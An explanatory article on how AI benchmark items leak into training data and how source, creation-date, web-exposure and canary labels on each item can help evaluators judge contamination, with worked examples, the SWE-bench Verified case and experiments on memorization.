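# Source, date and leakage labels on AI benchmark items

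## Benchmark items and how they leak into training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. The score is misleading if the model was trained on those questions. One response is to label each question with facts that help researchers judge whether a model is likely to have been trained on it, such as its source and the date it was written.

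### Items and scores

An item is one question or task and whatever is used to check the answer. In MMLU, a widely used test of school and university subjects, an item consists of a question, four options and the letter of the right option. In HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an item consists of the opening line of a Python function, a description of what it should do, a reference solution and tests to run on the model's code.

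Evaluation software sends each item to the model, checks the answer against the reference or the tests, and records a 1 if it is correct or a 0 if it is not. The score is the average of those marks. A model that gets 460 of 500 items right scores 92%, but the score doesn't show which items those were.

### How a language model is trained

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it in stages. During pre-training, the model processes a training corpus, a very large collection of text, and its internal numbers (the weights) are adjusted to make each actual next token more probable. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six fully open models from an institute in Abu Dhabi. Four of them were trained on roughly 22 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual text, a large part of which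 other language models had generated.

Post-training comes after pretraining and uses far less data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Between pretraining and post-training, many developers add mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset.

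A trained model contains no list of the texts it was trained on, and many developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot search that data for a particular benchmark item.

### Routes into the corpus

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as any leakage of evaluation data into training data. It separates cases where the training corpus contains only an item's question from cases where it also contains the answer. Leakage is the broader term, since a model can also find an answer during the test, for instance by searching the web. Exposure means that a model was trained on an item or an equivalent of it, whether or not this changed the model's answers.

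The simplest route into training data is copying. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the public training corpus of StarCoder, an open family of code models. Software flagged 6,643 pairs as possible near-duplicates, and two people reviewed each pair and confirmed 28% as real duplicates. Most benchmarks had little leakage, and the average share of leaked items was 4.8% for Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. But all 40 items of QuixBugs, a set of small programs with one faulty line each, were in the corpus, because somebody had copied the whole benchmark into a GitHub repository that StarCoder's developers collected along with millions of others.

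Benchmark items can enter training data without anyone copying the benchmark. Several of the affected benchmarks took their problems from coding-practice sites such as LeetCode, whose users post their solutions in personal repositories. SWE-bench Verified had 53 of its 500 items in the corpus because the benchmark and the corpus drew on the same GitHub bug reports.

Benchmark items also leak into training data when people quote them in forum threads, blog posts and papers, which web crawlers then collect. *K2-Horizon* lists this route and two others: synthetic training text generated from benchmark problems, and public datasets that still include their test splits.

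Newer benchmarks also reuse older ones, so a benchmark released this year may contain questions that have been online for a decade. For example, MultiPL-E consists partly of HumanEval problems translated into other programming languages, so a web page that explains a HumanEval problem also reveals part of a MultiPL-E item. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that large composite benchmarks make it harder to trace an item's origin.

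Post-training sets are much smaller than a pre-training corpus, but developers assemble them from exercises that look a lot like test questions. NVIDIA checked the post-training data for two of its models against 30 benchmarks (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). Its filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6% of those checked, across 22 of the 30 benchmarks. The percentage of training data that matches a test is therefore a poor measure of how much of the test has leaked. People's conversations with a released model can also expose benchmark material to its developer (Cheng, Chang and Wu, *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, 2025).

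### Decontamination by n-gram overlap

Developers try to find and remove test items from their training data, a process they call decontamination. They usually search for n-gram overlap, which is a run of n consecutive words or tokens that appears in both a test item and the training data. According to Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, while Meta used 10 tokens for Llama 2 and 8 for Llama 3.

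An invented benchmark item reads, "A ferry carries 36 cars on its first crossing and 9 fewer on its second. How many cars does it carry in all?" The software first puts the text in lower case and strips the punctuation, which leaves 23 words. It then slides a 13-word window along them one word at a time, producing 11 overlapping 13-grams. The first is "a ferry carries 36 cars on its first crossing and 9 fewer on". The software stores all 11 in an index and then slides the same window over every training document.

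Suppose one document is a pupil's post on a homework forum that reads, "Stuck on this: a ferry carries 36 cars on its first crossing and 9 fewer on its second. Is it 63?" The post shares 15 consecutive words with the item, so three of the 11 windows match. *Tmax* (2026), a report on training agents to use a computer terminal, applies a rule to its own training tasks that flags a text if even one window matches. Under that rule, the developer deletes the post, including the pupil's correct answer. If the pupil had written "a boat takes 36 cars over, then 27", no window would have matched and the developer would have kept the post.

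Real pipelines add refinements. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which documents an open training corpus, drops common words such as "the" before it builds the index and filters out stock exam instructions, so that unrelated tests with the same instructions do not count as a match. The K2 Team looks for runs of 8 tokens, extends each match as far as it goes, gives rare phrases more weight than common ones, and deletes the whole document if the score reaches 0.85. This removed 88,625 documents from the part of its data that it had finished cleaning. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for about 85% of the matches.

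The details of such a pipeline decide which scores it protects, so a claim to have decontaminated the data can describe very different amounts of work. The K2 Team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which it reports results, so the cleaning doesn't help anyone who later tests the models on the others. *Olmo 3* (2025), which covers another open model, describes cleaning that concentrated on mid-training and the stage that extends the model's context, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. The first version of this cleaning missed one reading-comprehension benchmark entirely because of a preprocessing error.

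Only someone who can search the training corpus can delete the text that overlaps with a benchmark, or leave the corpus alone and drop the affected items from the test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) did both in a study of a rule for selecting training documents. It rescored the models without the items that shared a 13-gram with the corpus, and it retrained a model after deleting the 0.13% of rows that overlapped. The rule's lead over random selection shrank from 4.13 to 3.40 percentage points.

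### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each item starts from a bug report or feature request that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the report. Two sets of hidden tests then run, one that fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and another that checks that nothing else broke. The item counts as solved only if every test passes.

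Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items. It kept 500 and published them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in model announcements. On 23 February 2026 the company withdrew its support for the benchmark, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

The first was that the tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of the items. In one, the hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a programmer who fixes the problem properly but picks another name fails. About 82 items were faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them fairly, the highest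 legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns on each item. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text for at least some items. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the fix and the task text from an item's identification number alone.

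The faults made each other worse, because when a test requires a name that the task never gives, a model that has memorized the original fix has an advantage over one that can only diagnose the bug. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. The model could have learned this from the project's public release notes rather than from the benchmark. OpenAI's probes show that the models had been exposed to some of the items, but the probes don't measure how much this raised any score, and OpenAI published no such estimate.

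In the same statement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. It later audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models each answer 920 of 1,000 items correctly. Model A trained on none of the items, while Model B's training data contained 400 of them with their answers.

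| | The 400 items in B's corpus | The other 600 items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 368 (92%) | 552 (92%) | 920 (92%) |
| Model B | 400 (100%) | 520 (87%) | 920 (92%) |

One would expect A to score about 92% on a new set of similar questions and B to score about 87%. The published totals do not show this difference. If c is the share of items a model has seen, a is its accuracy on those items and b is its accuracy on the rest, its score is c·a + (1 − c)·b. A reader who knows only that the score is 0.92 cannot determine c, a or b from this one equation.

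Two public base models (models that have not yet gone through post-training), MiMo-V2.5-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, averaged 80.01 and 79.86 over 20 benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question, and searched the continuation for other items from the same test. MiMo reproduced 73.8% of the HumanEval problems word for word, including the reference solutions, while Hy3 reproduced 6.7%. With every recited item marked wrong, MiMo's average fell to 75.03 and Hy3's to 78.55, which put Hy3 about 3.5 points ahead. This adjustment is harsh because a model may well be able to solve an item it has also memorized, and telling the two apart takes separate tests for memorization. It may also miss leaks, since a model can have trained on an item without reciting it.

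That is the argument for keeping results item by item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish every response and its score along with the total, and offers a repository of 10.7 million responses to more than 160,000 items as a start. These responses show which items a model got right. To check whether it succeeded on the items it was likely to have seen in training, an evaluator also needs information about the items themselves. An evaluator without access to the training corpus has to get that information elsewhere.

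Four labels help evaluators judge whether a benchmark item has leaked into a model's training data. The source label records where the item came from, such as an exam paper, a GitHub issue or an older benchmark. The creation date lets evaluators compare the item's age with the model's training cutoff, which is the date after which the developer says the training data contains little or nothing. The web-exposure label records how much of the item's text appears on public web pages or in text collections taken from them. The canary string is a unique random string that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can filter those files out of training data and others can test whether they did.

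## Remembering an item versus knowing the answer

The labels on an item can suggest whether a model trained on it. Evaluators usually also want to know whether the training raised the model's score and whether the model could answer a new question of the same kind. People use the word "memorization" for all of these, but a model can train on an item without scoring any higher on it, and training can raise its score on an item that it cannot recite.

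### Exposure, memorization, score gains and knowledge

Exposure is a fact about the training data. Anyone who has the corpus can look for it without running the model.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines verbatim memorization by a model's output. A tester prompts the model with the k tokens that come before a string in its training data and always takes the most probable next token. If the model produces the exact string, it has memorized it. For example, if a model trained on the invented ferry problem from the previous section continues the prompt "A ferry carries 36 cars on its first crossing" with "and 9 fewer on its second", it has memorized that continuation, with nine words of context.

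Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured memorization separately from exploitation, their term for a higher task score caused by exposure to test items. They pre-trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with sentences labelled by sentiment, including half of the test sentences. They measured memorization by having the model fill in the missing label, and exploitation by fine-tuning the model on the task and then testing it. In one run the model was 15 points better at filling in labels for test sentences it had seen in pre-training than for unseen ones, but less than 1 point better at the task. When the test sentences came early in training, the task gain reached 17 points, and the memorization measure was lower than that. A memorization test can therefore flag a score that exposure barely changed, or understate a large gain.

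Knowledge or skill carries over to items the model has not trained on in any form. A fair test for the ferry problem would use a different story with different numbers.

Recitation isn't perfect evidence of exposure either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token sequences that a model could complete from their first half, deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them word for word. Some had near-duplicates left in the data, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having trained on that text. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the completion rate fell to about 1%. A model that recites a long, unpredictable item has almost certainly trained on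 some version of it, though perhaps not on the copy in the benchmark.

### Hard cases

Nobody can work out the capital of Australia by reasoning alone, so knowing the answer to a factual question is a kind of remembering. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) takes up the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that knowledge is true belief, where a belief always belongs to a system of related beliefs, so a lucky guess doesn't count. On this view, a model that knows the capital should also be able to answer other questions that depend on the same fact, while a model that has only learned that the answer to item 212 is "B" will not. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues borrow a similar distinction from psychology, between semantic memory of general facts and episodic memory of particular events. They want language models to have semantic memory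 without episodic memory.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models on web text with added rewordings of MMLU questions and of short biographies of invented people. The models learned personal details from the biographies well enough to supply them in response to new prompts. When the rewordings were repeated many times, the larger model supplied the details from a name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. But the models failed the original MMLU questions. The researchers suspect that a handful of test questions is too little for a model to learn the task.

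A model can also recall an answer without recalling the question's wording. It may have learned to link an item's identifier, or one distinctive phrase, to the answer or its option letter. This would raise its score, but a search for recited text would not detect it. Training on an item can also lower a model's score on it when the format changes. Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous sentences, into training data in two formats. Models that had trained on an item in one format did worse on it in the other format than on items they had never trained on.

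A model may recite an item that it would have solved anyway. Marking every recited item wrong, as in the adjusted averages for MiMo and Hy3, penalizes the model for such items, while leaving every mark unchanged assumes that exposure never made a difference. Choosing between these approaches requires knowing how the same model would have done if it had never been exposed to the item.

### The effect of exposure as a counterfactual

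The quantity an evaluator wants is therefore a difference between two training runs:

effect on item i = (expected mark on i after training with i) − (expected mark on i after the same training without i)

The marks are expected values because both training and answering involve chance. An item that the model solves with or without exposure has an effect of 0. If the model would guess at random among four options without exposure but always answer correctly with it, the effect is 0.75.

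Zhang and colleagues estimated a quantity of this form for ordinary documents, using the accuracy of next-token predictions in place of a mark. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. A document's score was the average accuracy on it of the models that had trained on it, minus the average for those that had not. Easy documents tended to score low because models predicted them well without training on them. The hardest also scored low because even the models that trained on them could not learn them. If test questions behave the same way, exposure should improve results least on the very easy and very hard ones.

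Few people can afford 400 training runs of a large model, and a finished model exists in only one version, so there is no unexposed version to compare it with. Model B in the previous section got all 400 items in its corpus right and 87% of the other 600. If the two groups were equally hard, B would have got about 347 of the 400 right without exposure. Exposure would then have added about 53 marks, or 5.3 points on the whole benchmark. But the items that people copy most often may be older, easier or more famous than the rest. Even if the provenance of the 400 items is known exactly, the estimated effect still depends on the assumption that the two groups are equally hard.

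Better detection doesn't remove this problem. Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, trained models on 300 of 600 questions and tested several methods of detecting which ones had leaked. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, one method separated the leaked questions from the rest perfectly for two of the four models. That result does not measure how much the leak raised the models' scores.

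Dates also allow a comparison between models trained before a benchmark came out and models trained after it. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this on two existing collections of results. In a collection of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no model trained before their release. A larger collection of 69 models had a few, but they were old and weak, so exposure to a benchmark was correlated with ability. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the estimated effect of exposure was positive under one way of averaging the items and negative under another. The estimate became stable only for a benchmark released midway through the period, which had models of similar ability from before and after its release.

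### LeakScale

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) avoids these problems by creating the exposure. The experiment uses new tasks whose answers no model could already know or work out. Singh teaches one model half of the answers and a second model the other half, then compares their scores on each task.

Each task, which Singh calls a family because it comes in several wordings, has one missing value. A typical task calls for a Python function that returns the records whose value is at least some threshold, and the threshold is missing. The prompt includes a made-up key and four possible thresholds, such as 3, 5, 7 and 9. According to the prompt, a private registry assigns one of them to the key, but nothing in the task reveals which. The model picks a value, and a program looks up the finished function for that value and its results on hidden test data. Singh kept a family only if exactly one value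 passed every test and each wrong value failed at least a quarter of them. A model that has not learned the registry entry can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

Half of the 2,048 families are in Python and half are in SQLite, a database language. Singh split each half into two equal groups, A and B, balanced by task type and the position of the right answer. For each model and language, Singh trained two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Adapter A learned the registry entries for group A, adapter B learned those for group B, and both trained on the same background material. Every family therefore has one adapter that learned its answer and one that did not, and the effect is the average difference between them. Because the comparison is within each family, it doesn't matter if some families are harder than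 others.

Singh tested Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B with each adapter and with none, on three versions of every family, 16 times each, for a total of 589,824 generations. The table gives accuracy on the original version, then the effect of exposure on all three versions, in percentage points.

| Model and language | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect, original | Effect, paraphrase | Effect, renamed structure |
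|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQLite | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma, SQLite | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

The paraphrase rewords the task. The last version, which Singh calls an isomorphic transformation, renames the tables, columns or data fields but keeps the program's logic. The average effect was 6.33 points on the original, 6.28 on the paraphrase and 4.05 after renaming. All 12 effects have 95% confidence intervals above zero.

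The scores in the last two columns can come from recall, so they are not evidence that the models learned something general. The key and the right answer are the same in all three versions, and a model that has linked the two can recall the answer without the question's wording. The unexposed column is a better test of carry-over, since each adapter had trained on 512 other families in the same language and still scored at the level of guessing. There was no general rule to learn, and all of the gains came from recall.

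The existence of the effect is better established than its size. If a model recalls a share r of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is r + (1 − r)/4, so the gains on the original version correspond to recalling between 4% and 14% of the answers. Singh scaled down the adapters' influence by a different factor in each of the four cases and sampled Gemma's SQLite answers at a much higher temperature, which makes output more random. Other settings would have given different numbers. Each adapter also comes from a single training run, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

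### From fine-tuning to pre-training

In LeakScale, each registry entry appeared 32 times in each of two formats. These examples made up 8% to 19% of an adapter's training data, and the model was tested immediately after training. A benchmark item in a pre-training corpus is a far smaller share of the data, and trillions of other tokens may follow it. The same number of repetitions could have a much larger effect in pre-training, or no effect.

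For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues pre-trained models from scratch on web text with questions from seven benchmarks mixed in at random. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52% of held-out questions, 68% of questions inserted 4 times, 82% of those inserted 12 times and 92% of those inserted about 36 times (the paper's results table lists 32). The 40-point gain between held-out questions and those inserted most often is almost four times the largest gain in LeakScale.

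These models had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, called the Chinchilla-optimal amount after the study that recommended it. Many current models train on far more. When Bordt and colleagues gave a small model the questions early on and then trained it on five times the Chinchilla amount of fresh text, the advantage disappeared, even for questions inserted 144 times. They also inserted four benchmarks four times each partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and a further 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment and again found forgetting, except that questions inserted 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage. The paper suggests that those questions may have been easier.

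Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in their Hubble models, which have 1 and 8 billion parameters. Text inserted up to 256 times was memorized less strongly when the training data had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion. Text that appeared only in the first quarter of training was forgotten by the end, and text in the last quarter was memorized best. Magar and Schwartz found instead that their BERT models gained most from early exposure, but they trained on as little as 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and fine-tuned on the task before testing. The Hubble and OLMo results are a better guide for current models trained on trillions of tokens.

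In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on some questions from three of the benchmarks, but there was little or no gain on others from the same tests. So besides a correct label for whether an item was in the corpus, an evaluator would need to know how many copies there were, when they appeared in training and how much training followed.

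### Copies of a mathematics test

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of the number of copies directly. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require a written-out solution. They pre-trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set (5,000 problems, about 1.4 million tokens). They kept the total amount of training text the same for each model size.

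With 10 or fewer copies of the test in their training data, the models scored about as badly as models that had never trained on it. At around 100 copies, the score jumped to its ceiling. Accuracy fell back to almost zero when the problems were reworded or when only their numbers were changed. The models had no mathematical skill to begin with and did not gain any from training on the test.

Schaeffer and colleagues' rewording removed the gain on MATH, whereas Singh's paraphrases left it almost intact on LeakScale. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In LeakScale, a key that never changes points to one of four answers. In MATH, a small model has to reproduce a whole memorized solution, and its only cue is the wording of the problem.

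Schaeffer and colleagues also measured test loss, which is lower when the model gives the reference solutions a higher probability. Exposure to the test lowered this loss long before it changed the score. Loss usually falls with training compute C along a curve of the form L = E + C₀ · C^(−α), where E is the level that loss would stay above however much compute was used. They estimated E at 3.594 for the clean models. Almost every model trained on at least one copy of the test had a lower loss than that, although one copy did not change the number of problems solved. Taken literally, one copy lowered loss more than unlimited clean training would, but the estimate of E extrapolates from five small models.

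Later training can also improve a model's skill while worsening its benchmark score. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models that had seen fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for models that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, the same fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily exposed models appeared to get worse on the original test because they were forgetting its solutions, even as they improved on new problems.

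Recall on this kind of test is fragile because one wrong token can make the whole solution wrong. A model with a 99% chance of reproducing each token has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens without error and a 2% chance of reproducing 400. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which can keep it on the memorized solution. Raising the temperature to 1 cut scores by a factor of about 2 for lightly exposed models and by up to 40 for heavily exposed ones. But with enough copies in the training data, each further token becomes so certain that length hardly matters at low temperature.

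The doses were very large, with 100 copies making up about 2% of the biggest model's training text. A model with real mathematical ability might need fewer copies to benefit, since it could reconstruct a partly memorized solution. The experiment shows that performance can change abruptly as the number of copies increases, but it doesn't establish a threshold for frontier models.

### Estimating the effect in finished models

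An evaluator who cannot retrain a model without the test questions needs another way to estimate how much they raised its score. Xiao and Cheng subtracted a model's accuracy on paraphrased questions from its accuracy on the originals, then subtracted the same difference for a clean model. They tested the method on versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on known material. The estimated gain averaged 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the test questions and −1.2 points for models fine-tuned only on the benchmark's legitimate training set.

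The subtraction is essential because a paraphrase can be harder than the original. On HellaSwag, clean models did about 21 points worse on the reworded questions, as large a gap as deliberate contamination produced. The method misses anything that carries over to the new wording, including the kind of recall that Singh measured. Models fine-tuned on the paraphrases showed a gap of −9.1 points, so this measure rated them as less contaminated than clean models.

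## The item record and the source field

Evaluators can use labels such as source and creation date only if someone stores them with each item. An item record is the structured data a benchmark keeps for one item, usually as an entry in a machine-readable file. Current records differ widely in their fields, partly because most of their designers were not trying to detect leakage.

### Fields in existing records

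*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* defines a schema (a list of permitted fields) for OpenEval, its repository of responses from 444 models. An OpenEval record begins with an identifier, the time the repository added the item, and optional details about the person who contributed it. A block named "source" follows, which must contain a benchmark name and version and may also contain tags and links to the paper and dataset. The rest of the record holds the item's text, the reference answer, and the models' responses with their scores.

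The source block identifies the benchmark, not the material behind the item. If a benchmark's makers copied a question from a 2009 exam, the record has no field for the exam or its year. The only date the record gives for an item is when the item entered OpenEval, which may be years after someone wrote the question. The record also has no field for a licence, web exposure, a canary string or suspected contamination. OpenEval's home page describes each entry as self-contained, which is largely true for someone studying how models answered, but anyone looking for leakage has to go back to the original benchmark. The paper proposes a shared channel for reporting an item's known uses, release status and any suspected contamination. For now this is a plan for community governance, and none of it is in the schema.

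*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for evaluation results, with an optional record for each item. The record has no dedicated leakage field, although benchmark makers could put such information in its free-form metadata. It does have a content hash, a short string computed from the question and reference answer. Two copies of an item have the same hash even if their identifiers differ. When the researchers reran some published evaluations, the official and new results for one benchmark had no hashes in common, because a change in row order had caused the two runs to draw different examples under the same benchmark name. However, the hash identifies only the exact text, so correcting a typo in the question produces a new hash.

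*AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) includes more information about provenance. It is a test of reasoning about sound, with 201 items from nine sources. In one type of item, the model must work out a car's speed from a recording of it passing a microphone. Each record contains the question, the answer, the exact prompts, the source, the licence and a contamination flag. The flag is a judgement based on provenance. Recordings from research collections with no published questions count as lower risk. One item comes from MMAR, an existing benchmark whose questions, answers and explanations are public, so the researchers marked it as high risk. They rejected three other kinds of MMAR question for the same reason. The paper describes these records as part of a proposed release, and some permissions to redistribute the audio remain unconfirmed.

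FormationEval, a released benchmark, has the most detailed source fields of the group. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (Ermilov, 2026) presents 505 questions drawn from two textbooks and a set of open university course materials. Each record includes the source's identifier, title, chapter, licence and retrieval date. The field for how the question relates to the source is always "concept_based", meaning that the question uses an idea from the chapter without copying its sentences. Each record also has a low, medium or high contamination-risk label, which Ermilov describes as an estimate that nobody can check directly.

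Other benchmarks keep some of this information. *Know2Guess* (2026) stores source identifiers and question hashes. The word-meaning benchmark in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) keeps the history of each label, including the choices of its three reviewers, so users can see why an answer changed. Its makers never edit a released version. They put corrections in a new version with its own hash, which prevents two evaluators from unknowingly using different answer keys.

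### A complete record for an invented item

Suppose a benchmark about local history contains this question: "How many years after it was first lit did the Ostrey lighthouse change from oil to electricity?" The answer is 52. The question's writer took the two dates, 1879 and 1931, from a harbour board report. The lighthouse and the report are both invented for this example. A complete record might look like this.

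| Field | Example value | Who can fill it in | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ostrey-0147, version 1 | Benchmark maker | Look for duplicates |
| Question and answer | The question above; "52" | Item writer | Have a second person answer it from the source |
| Content hash | 7c1e…a90b | Anyone with the text | Compute it again |
| Source document | Ostrey Harbour Board, annual report for 1931, page 14 | Item writer | Open the report at that page |
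| Evidence | "first lit in 1879"; "electric lamp in service from March 1931" | Item writer | Search the report for both phrases |
| Derivation | A person wrote the question and calculated the answer from two dates | Item writer | Compare the question with the source and earlier drafts |
| Parent item | None | Item writer | Search older benchmarks for the question |
| Licence | Item: free to reuse with credit. Report: all rights reserved | Benchmark maker | Read the terms of both |
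| Creation date | 12 May 2026 | Item writer | Look at dated drafts or file history |
| Release status | Unpublished; used to test two commercial models in June 2026 | Benchmark maker | Compare with access and test logs |
| Web exposure | No copy of the question; two pages with the answer; searched 2 June 2026 | Anyone with a search tool | Repeat the search |
| Canary string | Present in every benchmark file | Benchmark maker | Search the files for it |
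| Risk label | Medium | A rater with written criteria | Have a second person rate it |
| Reported leaks | None | Anyone with evidence | Examine the evidence |

The item writer should fill in the source, evidence, derivation and creation date while writing the question, because other people may not be able to reconstruct them later. Anyone with the text can compute the hash or repeat the web search at any time. Some of the checks are weak. For example, a second rater can show that two people apply the criteria consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that "medium" is the right rating.

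The parent-item field is for questions translated, reworded or copied from an older benchmark, like the HumanEval problems in MultiPL-E. Without it, an old question can look new, because the new version gets its own creation date and hash. The record should give the parent's identifier and describe what changed.

An item record needs separate licence entries for the question and its source document, because permission to reuse the question doesn't cover the document. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, audited nearly 4,000 public datasets, mostly training data. Source information often disappears when people repackage a dataset, so the auditors had to trace the material back through chains of repositories, websites and papers. For more than 55% of the content, the dataset's licence was inconsistent with the restrictions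 on its sources. A benchmark that copies its licence field from the last repository in such a chain may repeat the error.

The record has no field for exposure, because exposure depends on the model as well as the item. One model may have been trained on the harbour board's report while another was not. An evaluator can search each model's training corpus for the details in the record, if the developer allows it.

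### Checking the source field

A source field can be complete and still be wrong. In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) audited Probity, a benchmark of 470 items about company-financing documents. A person had read each document, recorded the answer and stored a supporting quotation with a pointer to the filing. The models received only an excerpt from the filing, called a window. Alam searched the filings and windows for each quotation rather than relying on file names or identifiers to find the right document.

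The quotation was in the filing for 416 items and absent for 5. Alam could not check the other 49, or about 10%. Reporting these separately matters because a pass-or-fail audit would have to count them as passes or failures. In total, 36 items failed the audit, 31 of them only because the quotation did not appear in the window.

Some of the failures came from how the record stored its evidence. For 17 items, the "quotation" was a percentage that the annotator had calculated, so no search could have found it in the filing. The Ostrey record would have the same problem if its evidence field contained "52 years", since the report gives only the two dates. Storing both dates and explaining the calculation in the derivation field lets another person check the answer.

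It also helps to record where the answer came from, since its source may differ from that of the question's material. In AuDiR's car items, the sound comes from a recording, but the answer comes from the speed the driver set on the cruise control. An earlier version of another AuDiR task asked which of two vessels was taller, based on the sound of water filling them. The researchers had calculated the answers from the pitch of the same recordings, and the calculation gave the wrong order for one pair of vessels. They replaced the calculated answers with heights measured by ruler. An audit that checked only the source of the audio would have missed the mistake.

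### Derivative leakage

Removing every copy of a question from a training corpus doesn't necessarily remove its answer. For the Ostrey item, an evaluator has to consider the item itself, the harbour board report the writer took the dates from, and any other documents with the same information. For example, an encyclopedia entry might give both dates, or a tourist website might say that the lighthouse burned oil for 52 years.

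Derivative leakage occurs when a model can answer an item because it trained on the source document, even though nobody published the item itself. Suppose the Ostrey question tests whether a model can find two dates in a report supplied with the prompt and subtract one from the other. A model that trained on the report may already know the dates and answer without reading the copy in the prompt. A search for 13-word overlaps with the question would not find the report, because the two share no long run of words. A canary string in the benchmark's files would not help either, because the report was never in those files.

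Training on the source is not always leakage. If the Ostrey question belongs to a test of historical knowledge, a model can legitimately learn the dates from the report. The same is true of FormationEval, whose questions are new but based on textbooks that may well be in training corpora. Ermilov designed the questions to be answerable without the chapter, and the best of 72 models answered 504 of the 505 correctly. That score is good evidence that the model knows the subject as the textbooks teach it, but not of how it would do on material that no textbook covers.

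The distinction matters more when the benchmark supplies a document. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) contains 5,525 question-and-answer pairs based on public reports from 122 publishers, each with a link to the authoritative version of its source. The paper warns that current models may have been trained on parts of the reports, and says readers should therefore treat the scores as a measure of retrieving and combining information, not of recall. But a model that has memorized a report can give the right answer after retrieving the wrong passage, so anyone who wants to measure retrieval has to score the retrieved passages separately.

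Another check is to remove the source and ask the question again. AuDiR does this by withholding the recording. Gemini-3.8-flash, the one model tested, answered 29.3% of the items correctly when given the recording and the question. Given the question and the relevant physical or musical rule but no recording, it scored 23.9%, about the same as guessing among four options. Across the benchmark, then, there was little sign that the model could answer without the audio. The test is much less informative about single items, because a model that guesses will get about a quarter of them right. It also can't distinguish memory of the source from clues in the question, so a high score without the source would need further investigation.

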